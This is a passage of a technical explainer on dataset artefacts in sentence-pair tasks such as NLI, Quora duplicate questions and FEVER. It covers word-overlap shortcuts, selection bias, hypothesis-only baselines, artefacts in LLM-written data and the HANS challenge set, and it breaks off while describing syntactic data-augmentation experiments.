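# Dataset artefacts, word-overlap shortcuts and re-weighting in language models

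## How a training set can teach a model the wrong rule

A dataset artefact is a pattern in a collection of examples that comes from the way people built the collection, not from the task the examples should teach. Language models learn such patterns easily. If most sentence pairs that share many words have the same label, a model can learn to compare words instead of meanings, score well on an ordinary test, and fail on pairs where the shared words suggest the wrong label. Re-weighting, one family of remedies, multiplies the error on each training example by a weight so that examples that go against the pattern count for more. Much of the research on artefacts and re-weighting uses tasks in which a model labels the relation between two pieces of text.

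### Three sentence-pair tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built one of the first large datasets for the task, the Stanford corpus known as SNLI, and describe it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three new sentences for each caption, one per label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), a successor called MultiNLI,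 or MNLI, followed a similar procedure but took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

Duplicate-question detection is the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The standard dataset comes from the question-and-answer website Quora and contains about 400,000 pairs. In the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, "What is your dream car?" and "Which one would be your dream car?" are labelled "duplicate".

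Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or leaves it undecided. In an example from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A complete system must first find that sentence in Wikipedia. Classifying the claim is then much like NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

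### What fine-tuning rewards

Researchers usually train a model for these tasks by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on the labelled pairs. For each pair, the model outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function then returns a number that is close to zero if the correct label received a high probability and large if it received a low one. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times over the dataset.

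The loss depends only on the model's answers, so it cannot separate two rules that give the same answers on the training data. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a set of talk slides by He He (2022), illustrates this with a handful of film reviews in which every positive review ends in an exclamation mark and no negative one does. Both "predict positive if the writer recommends the film" and "predict positive if the last character is an exclamation mark" fit these reviews perfectly. Only a review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" would distinguish the rules, and the training set has none.

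A rule like the one about exclamation marks is a shortcut, a rule that a model learns from an artefact and that works on most of the training data but fails elsewhere. The shortcut that researchers have studied most closely in sentence pairs uses word overlap, also called lexical overlap, which is the share of words in one sentence that also appear in the other. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give a case where this shortcut works and one where it fails. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", so a model that assumes entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words gets this pair right. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" has the same overlap with that hypothesis but doesn't entail it, so the model gets this pair wrong.

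Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put the notion of an artefact into a formula. A feature *a* and a label *y* form an artefact if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if the label is more or less common among examples with the feature than in the dataset as a whole. This is easy to check by counting, but it is too broad on its own, because any feature that really bears on the answer satisfies it too. The word "not" often does change whether one sentence contradicts another. He He accordingly separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a famous film's title in a review, from features that a model needs but that do not settle the label alone, and puts negation and word overlap in the latter group. So the artefact in the case of overlap is the excess: the part of the association that the construction of the dataset added. Nobody can read that part off the counts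 without some view of what the association would be in ordinary language.

### Selection bias

The builders of these datasets could hardly have avoided making choices that depend on the label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, point out that two sentences drawn at random from a large collection would almost always be unrelated. A dataset made that way would consist nearly entirely of neutral or non-duplicate pairs. To get a usable balance, builders have to find examples of each label separately, and any difference between the sources they use can end up distinguishing the labels.

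When Quora built its dataset of question pairs, its staff found that their original sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so they added negative examples, partly from pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Related questions seldom use exactly the same words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports only about 1,000 pairs in the dataset with identical words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model therefore had few examples, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", from which to learn that word order matters.

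The added questions also left a trace in how often each question occurs in the Quora data. Some questions occur many times and others only once or twice, and two frequent questions are likely to be duplicates of each other. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a classifier on three such counts, without any of the text. It labelled 79.6% of the test pairs correctly, on a test set where always giving the same answer scores 50%. They call features of this kind "leakage features".

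In SNLI, the way workers wrote the hypotheses tied the wording to the label. A worker who needs a sentence that is certainly true can copy the caption but drop a detail, and one who needs a false sentence can quickly write it using negation. Some workers also reused one sentence for many captions, although the project's guidance forbade it, and the more often a hypothesis recurs in SNLI, the more likely it is to be an entailment. Thorne and colleagues met a similar habit while building FEVER. Most of their annotators had trouble negating a claim except by inserting "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this by highlighting altered claims that contained the word.

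Statisticians call this selection bias, a distortion that arises because the way people chose or wrote the examples depends on the examples' labels. The idea comes from econometrics. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, considered how to estimate what women could earn when the data contain wages only for women who have jobs. Whether a woman takes a job depends partly on the wage she could get, so the sample leaves out some women for reasons related to the wages being studied. As a result, a variable that affects only who enters the sample can look like a cause of the outcome. For instance, having children may seem to lower wages when it only affects which women work. A dataset artefact can likewise seem to determine an example's label when it only reflects how people chose or wrote the examples.

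Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, carried the idea over to machine learning. Each example has features *x*, a label *y* and a selection variable *s*, which equals 1 if the example enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. What matters is what *s* depends on:

- If *s* depends on neither the features nor the label, the dataset is a fair sample.
- If *s* depends on the features alone, some kinds of example become rarer, but among examples with the same features the labels keep their proportions.
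- If *s* depends on the label alone, the overall frequencies of the labels shift.
- If *s* depends on both, the relation between features and label changes as well. In that case nobody can hope to recover the true relation from the selected examples, unless they also know the variables that controlled the selection.

According to Zadrozny, Heckman's central insight was that estimating each observation's probability of entering the sample is enough to correct the model. Re-weighting uses the same idea. But Zadrozny's own correction assumes that selection depends only on the features, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues place sentence-pair datasets in the hardest case, where selection depends partly on the label. Any correction in that case requires further assumptions about how the dataset's builders chose the sentence pairs.

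### Other things called bias

Selection bias in this sense differs from social prejudice, although a model can acquire prejudice in a similar way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a system that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. Such a system would treat people unfairly even if its training data recorded past decisions perfectly. A word-overlap artefact need not concern any group of people, and is a problem because it makes the model give wrong answers.

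Research on multiple-choice questions uses "selection bias" in a different sense, to mean a model's tendency to choose certain answer options whatever they contain. The model makes these selections when it answers, whereas the sense that matters for re-weighting concerns selections people made before training began. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces the tendency mainly to a preference for particular option letters and only partly to the options' positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term the same way and reports that some models avoided option D. The effect has shrunk in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each model five solved examples, then moved the correct answer through all four positions. Accuracy varied by 56.9 percentage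 points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

### A toy dataset of 1,000 pairs

An invented dataset of 1,000 NLI pairs, half of them entailments, illustrates the arithmetic. For simplicity, "contradiction" and "neutral" are merged into "non-entailment", and each pair's word overlap is either high or low.

| | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 450 | 50 |
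| Low overlap | 50 | 450 |

Entailments make up 90% of the high-overlap pairs but only 50% of the whole set, so overlap meets the formal condition for an artefact. The overlap rule predicts "entailment" when overlap is high and "non-entailment" when it is low. It is right on 450 high-overlap pairs and 450 low-overlap pairs, which gives it a score of 90%. The other 100 pairs are counterexamples, meaning training pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

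Suppose these pairs came from a pool of 1,800, with 450 in each of the four cells, so that overlap carried no information about the label. Suppose the builders then kept every pair in which overlap and label agree and one in nine of the rest. That selection alone would produce the table. The artefact appears because a pair's chance of entering the dataset depends on the combination of its label and overlap. Selecting on only one of them would not have created it. If the builders had dropped eight out of nine non-entailments regardless of overlap, entailments would have become more common, but equally so at high and low overlap. If they had dropped eight out of nine low-overlap pairs regardless of label, each overlap group would still have been half entailment.

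The overlap rule's accuracy depends on the test set. Researchers commonly split one collection at random into training and test data. The test set is then in-distribution, so it has the same artefacts as the training set and the rule again scores 90%. On a test set where overlap and label are independent, with 250 pairs for each combination of the two, the rule scores 50%, which is chance level. On high-overlap non-entailments alone, it scores 0%. This is the rule's worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and surface feature where it does worst.

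In principle, an in-distribution score below 100% shows that a model has not learned entailment, but this is hard to judge on real data because annotators disagree. When Bowman and colleagues had several people label the same SNLI pairs, an individual's label matched the majority's 89.0% of the time, so a model's score of 90% on such data would hardly seem suspicious. Geirhos and colleagues show that in-distribution tests can also miss a shortcut in a simple image task. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When they changed the layout, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned locations rather than shapes.

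### Why the loss asks for little more

McCoy and colleagues argue that when a heuristic is usually right, the loss function gives a model little incentive to learn anything harder. The toy dataset allows a rough check. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss for such tasks, each pair contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A model that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses only overlap, and assigns a probability of 90% to the label that overlap suggests, has an average loss of 0.33. It removes more than half of the avoidable loss without learning anything about who did what to whom.

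The model still has some incentive to get the 100 counterexamples right, because they now account for about 70% of the remaining loss. The push that a pair exerts on the model's output is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong label, which is 90% for a counterexample and 10% for any other pair. There are nine times as many other pairs, so the counterexamples supply half of the total push. But the model can get them right without learning how word order and grammar affect meaning. A model with many parameters can memorise 100 pairs one by one. It can also cover some of them with another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, which McCoy and colleagues suggest. Both methods lower the training loss, but neither helps with a new sentence about an actor and a judge. Giving the counterexamples more weight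 strengthens their push but doesn't determine how the model learns to get them right.

### Kinds of evidence

Counting labels and features can show that a dataset contains an artefact, but not that a model uses it. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it, but Ravuru and Srivastava stress that this figure alone is not evidence about a model trained on the data. They fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and found several features associated with contradiction that BERT relied on and RoBERTa did not.

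Challenge sets test a model's behaviour on examples where a given shortcut fails, as HANS does for word overlap in NLI. A low score is consistent with the model using the shortcut but does not quite prove it, because the new sentences may also contain constructions that were rare in its training data. Mathematical analysis can show under what assumptions a set of weights would remove the bias, and whether training would preserve their effect. Experiments that train models with and without re-weighting measure what the method changes in practice. To find out whether a model with better scores still depends on overlap, researchers have to examine the trained model. They can edit the overlap out of an input and see whether the prediction changes, or look for the feature in the model's internal representations.

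## What counting shows about the training data

Researchers can look for artefacts without training a full model. They can count how often a feature occurs with each label, or train a simple classifier on only part of each example and measure how often it still predicts the right label.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

A hypothesis without its premise should reveal little about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, checked this by removing the premises from SNLI and MNLI and training a classifier on the hypotheses. Their classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on text from the same genres as the training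 data and 52.3% on text from other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

To see which words made this possible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a word and a label occur together than expected by chance. The lists suggest how the crowd workers saved effort. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because workers replaced "dog", "guitar" and "beach" with them. For neutral hypotheses, workers added details that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing so "to help provide for her family". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction,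 probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample entailment about "animals outdoors" contains two of the words later found to signal entailment, and the sample neutral sentence ends with a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". But even the most revealing words occur in only a small part of the data, so the workers must have had many different habits.

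Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be short, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers made many of them by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses with complete overlap are entailments.

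Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. But the network also did well on SPR, where templates generated the sentences from existing linguistic annotations. It scored 86.6% there without the premises, while the best published result for a model with both sentences was 80.6%.

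Translation does not remove the pattern either. *AmericasNLI* is a dataset in Indigenous languages of the Americas whose examples derive from SNLI-style data. According to *AmericasNLI* (2021), the best method averaged 44.2% accuracy using only the hypotheses, compared with about 33% by chance.

A hypothesis-only classifier can also miss artefacts that depend on comparing the two sentences. On SICK, another of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' network scored 56.9%, no better than always guessing the most common label. Zhang and colleagues later gave a classifier 15 simple features of each text pair, including word overlap and the difference in length, and it scored 70.1% on SICK. Some of that gain may reflect real information about entailment rather than artefacts.

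### How often the overlap rule is right in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. Of these, 2,158 are labelled "entailment" and 261 are not, so the overlap rule is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with the negation shortcut and still keep the overlap rule, so the other 128 are clearer evidence against the rule.

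McCoy and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The rule is right on 1,274 of these and wrong on 72, an accuracy of 95%. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the rule is right on 82% of the remaining pairs, in which the hypothesis skips or rearranges words. So MNLI supports relying on copied fragments more strongly than it supports ignoring word order in general.

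Pairs with complete overlap make up less than 1% of MNLI. Looser overlap is much more common but less informative. Ravuru and Srivastava report that 39% of the validation pairs have a word overlap above one half, and that 54% of those are entailments. Re-weighting can make existing counterexamples count for more but cannot supply new ones, and there are only a few hundred where the overlap rule is most reliable.

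### Claims without evidence

Fact-verification data have a similar weakness. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, fine-tuned BERT on the claims in FEVER without the evidence. The model chose correctly among "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

The obvious way to find the responsible phrases is to compute, for each phrase *w* and label *l*, the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, p(l | w). But this share is easily extreme for rare phrases. One that occurs once has a share of 100% for whatever label its claim happens to have. Schuster and colleagues therefore used local mutual information (LMI):

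LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm is large if the label is much more common with the phrase than in the dataset overall. The factor in front, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in which this phrase appears in a claim with this label. A phrase needs both a strong association with the label and a high frequency to get a high score.

The bigram, or two-word phrase, with the highest LMI for "refutes" is "did not", at about 0.0015. Of its occurrences in the training set, 83% are in refuted claims. "Yet to" is more strongly associated with refuted claims, at 90%, but its LMI is only 0.0007 because it occurs less than half as often. Evidently the highlighting in FEVER's interface did not stop annotators from inserting "not". Several other phrases near the top of the list, such as "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", negate a claim without using "not".

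A classifier might reject a claim without seeing evidence because it learned from other text that the claim is false, rather than because of how the claim is worded. Schuster and colleagues estimated how much this contributes by training two versions of a simpler network. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text and scored 57.3%, while the other started with random ones and scored 54.1%. Since the difference is small and both scores are far above 33.3%, most of the advantage seems to come from how annotators worded the claims.

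### Predicting duplicates without reading the questions

The leakage features in the Quora data are counts that do not depend on the wording of the questions. If each question is drawn as a point and each pair as a line joining two points, the features for a pair are the number of lines at the first question, the number at the second, and the number of other questions joined to both. When Zhang and colleagues tested the counts separately, the number of questions joined to both reached 79.66% accuracy alone, the same as all three together, and the other two reached 74.75%.

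Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the non-duplicate pairs that Quora's staff added to balance an original sample with too many duplicates. They suggest that many of the questions in these pairs entered the dataset only for that purpose and so occur only once or twice. Such a question has few partners, so it shares few with any other question. Questions from the original sample could occur in many pairs and share many partners. The counts would then indicate which source a pair came from, and the source predicts the label. This remains a hypothesis because Quora did not publish every detail of its procedure.

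Whatever the explanation, the counts have no bearing on whether two questions mean the same thing. They also depend on the whole collection, including the test pairs, so a website comparing two newly written questions would have nothing to count. The counts are therefore a clearer case of an artefact than word overlap is.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same leak in five other datasets. SICK appears twice below because it has labels for both entailment and similarity. MSRP is a set of paraphrases, and the ByteDance data come from a competition on detecting fake news. The last column gives the accuracy of a neural network that reads both texts.

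| Dataset | Most common label | Three leakage features | Network reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 50.0% | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| ByteDance | 68.6% | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| SICK (similarity) | 50.3% | 55.5% | 70.2% |
| SNLI | 33.7% | 36.6% | 77.6% |
| MSRP | 66.5% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| SICK (entailment) | 56.7% | 56.7% | 71.3% |
| MNLI (same genres) | 35.6% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

They concluded that four of the six datasets were biased: Quora, ByteDance, SICK and SNLI. The size of the bias varies greatly. In Quora, the counts do almost as well as a network given the text of the questions, while in SNLI they add only three percentage points. MNLI has no leak of this kind, but many of its labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and complete word overlap nearly always means entailment.

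### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write much of the text that crowd workers were once hired to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether using models instead avoids the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers, and had each model write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. Then they fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 86% to 96% on the models' data and 72% on SNLI.

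The models repeated themselves much more than the crowd workers had. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 contradictions. Mistral began entailments with "There" so often that 99% of the hypotheses containing the capitalised word were entailments. "There" was the first word of the sample entailment in the instructions. A simple classifier using only ten words labelled more than 60% of each model's data correctly, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

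The artefact exists even though most of the labels are correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. "Two women are swimming in a pool", for example, does contradict a caption about two women hiking. But GPT-4 wrote much the same sentence for thousands of other captions, so checking labels individually cannot reveal the artefact.

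Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied unfiltered output from 2023 models. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.2, write an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, with instructions meant to prevent artefacts. The instructions prohibited high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, contradictions made by adding "not", and hypotheses for the same premise that differed in length by more than four words. Some artefacts appeared anyway. The team then discarded every example that either of two classifiers labelled correctly and had GPT-5.2 write replacements. Only about 2% of the examples passed the first round.

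Guessing labels from word overlap alone shows how much of the overlap shortcut remained after filtering. For each premise, the hypothesis with the highest overlap counted as the entailment, the next as the contradiction and the lowest as neutral. Before filtering, these guesses had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 56.95%. In the final dataset, the score fell to 39.66% on the "hard" set, which consists of rewritten examples, but only to 54.09% on the "normal" set, which is twice as large. Filtering therefore did little to reduce the shortcut in most of the dataset.

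The filtering also seems to have replaced one artefact with another. Guessing the label from the length of the hypothesis worked slightly better on the hard set (54.04%) than on the unfiltered data (51.02%). Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to an excess of entailments in the hard set. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of such effects in 2018. If a team removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is not "contradiction".

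Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted two Gemma models with only the hypotheses from SEA-NLI, and the models scored between 21% and 29%, below chance. This is reassuring, but the models were not trained on SEA-NLI, so they could not have learned which words go with which label in this dataset. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a low score from a classifier trained the way Poliak and colleagues trained theirs.

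### Is every single-word correlation an artefact?

Some words that give away labels in SNLI, such as "cat", have nothing to do with contradiction, while others, such as "nobody", often do make a sentence contradict another. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed treating both kinds the same. They argued that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should make any label more likely, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, and a company that only wants to sort reviews has good reason to use it. But people also write "not amazing", or use the word sarcastically. A system that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write without learning how a sentence expresses an opinion.

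Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Someone draws an example from a pool in which a feature *x* is unrelated to a label *y* that is either 0 or 1. If the example has the feature and the label 0, the person throws it away with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples with the feature that remain, the share with label 1 is

P(y = 1 | x = 1) = 1 / (2 − r).

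With no rejection, the share is one half. The toy dataset of 1,000 pairs was built by dropping eight out of nine high-overlap non-entailments, so *r* is 8/9 and the formula gives 90%, the figure in the table. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the bias easier to detect.

The test for detecting it uses a z-statistic, which compares the observed share with the share expected if the word carried no information:

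z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. With so many tests, some words would pass an ordinary threshold by chance, so they set a stricter one, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must have one label about 57% of the time to count as an artefact. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough.

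The test therefore picks out many common words with slight leanings, such as "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" for entailments, which a ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss. A larger dataset will also tend to have more artefacts by this definition, even if its builders were no more biased, so totals are hard to compare. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a dataset of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, reports 83 artefacts among 3,852 words and describes them as too infrequent to matter much.

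Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition includes both correlations that can make a model unreliable and correlations that do not. Suppose a set of restaurant reviews mentions pizza and sushi equally often, and 80% of the pizza reviews but 20% of the sushi reviews are positive, so "pizza" predicts a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the opinion unchanged, and reviewers elsewhere may prefer sushi. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion. A model that learns to associate "delicious" with praise will err only where the word is negated or changes its meaning. Eisenstein would remove correlations like the one with "pizza", where a word predicts the label but replacing the word would not change the label.

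A word can also matter without correlating with the label. Suppose half of the positive reviews take the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones take the form "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, although changing any of them would reverse it. Ordinary writing rarely has this balance, because people don't negate exactly half of their sentences. Nearly every word that matters will therefore correlate somewhat with the label in a fair sample. Eisenstein concludes that counting cannot separate the harmful correlations from the rest without knowledge of the task.

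Word overlap is a difficult case on this view because it is relevant to the label but doesn't determine it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones like "pizza". A method that makes the label completely independent of overlap may therefore remove some useful information along with the artefact.

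Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can be a misleading clue to the label, but argue that balancing single words does not solve the problem. In their example, a training set has four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise "very good" as positive and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but by the same argument longer combinations would need balancing too. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing in the dataset to learn.

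Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no other information should assume that they are. A perfectly balanced dataset would keep a model from learning such defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that partial balancing can help models generalise, so their argument is only against making perfect balance the goal.

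Gardner and colleagues' standard makes most sense for a test set, which is meant to test whether a model can do the task without easy cues. For training data, Eisenstein's argument is more persuasive, because anyone who re-weights a training set has to decide which correlations to weaken and by how much, and cannot decide this from a z-statistic alone.

### Correlations that a model may not use

The highest odds ratio that Ravuru and Srivastava measured in MNLI was 10, for pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This feature had no effect on the answers of either model they fine-tuned, possibly because it occurs in only 1% of the pairs.

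The hypothesis-only results leave a similar gap, because those classifiers were trained on hypotheses alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports results for models trained on complete MNLI pairs but tested without the premises. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained model, all scored about 35%, within one percentage point of the score from always choosing the most common label. An older type of network reached 45%. The pre-trained models may have made little use of the give-away words, or they may have used them only when a premise was present and defaulted to a single answer when it was missing.

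Gardner and colleagues found more sign of an effect when they tested ALBERT, a small pre-trained model fine-tuned on SNLI, on single-word inputs. The model's probability for contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for words with a high z-statistic for that label than for words with a low one. For entailment the difference was 14.7 points. They caution that such inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a full sentence.

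## Tests in which word overlap gives the wrong answer

A challenge set isolates a shortcut by keeping the surface feature the same while the correct label varies. If every hypothesis in a test uses only words from its premise, a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" every time, getting all the entailments right and all the other pairs wrong. A model that fails because the sentences are difficult should make mistakes on both kinds of pair, so accuracy on each kind is more informative than the total score.

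### HANS

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS ("Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems"), a widely used set of this kind for NLI. It covers three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. A model with the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The subsequence heuristic limits this to unbroken runs of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic limits it further to complete grammatical units, such as clauses.

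| Heuristic | Pair where it works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

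For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for pairs where it works and five for pairs where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments. They also kept the pairs for each heuristic separate, so in the lexical overlap group, for example, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

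HANS has two controls that rule out other explanations for a model's answers. First, its nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction, such as doctors visiting lawyers. A pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would let a model reject the hypothesis because books don't read. Second, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the templates use. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn that from training examples in which "believe" only takes a person as its object.

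HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but it could be true even if the actor did. When a model trained on MNLI answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the answer counts as "non-entailment".

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without using word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree, and BERT was the state of the art at the time. The models scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI. On HANS they nearly always predicted "entailment", so they got almost all the entailments right but, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the non-entailments, where guessing would have given 50%.

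BERT's accuracy varied by construction. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where the correct answer was that "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists. It scored 0% on sentences that only swap subject and object. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", about half the time it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not implied, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced".

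### Adding the missing examples to the training data

These failures could come from the models' architecture or from the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI. To find out, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training set, about 8% of its size, and retrained all four models. BERT, ESIM and SPINN then did very well on HANS. DA still failed wherever word order mattered, a limit of its architecture. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

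To check whether the retrained models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. In one experiment, BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps although the added pairs contained none. But its accuracy there fell from 100% to 3% on pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which entails "The banker ran". When the added data contained non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the entailed ones. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

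McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at choosing verb forms that agree with the subject, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore seemed to have the relevant information, but training on MNLI did little to make the model use it. Architecture also matters, since SPINN did somewhat better than ESIM and DA on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data.

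Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, proposed two competing hypotheses for why BERT fails these tests. If BERT represents syntax but has not connected it with inference, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If BERT's representations lack the syntactic information, it will need many examples of every construction.

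"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" describes new training pairs made by swapping the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. For example, one pair has the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and the label "neutral". The pairs were not checked by hand, so some labels are wrong. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, then the seller probably met the buyer, so "neutral" would be the wrong label. BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI with 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs added.

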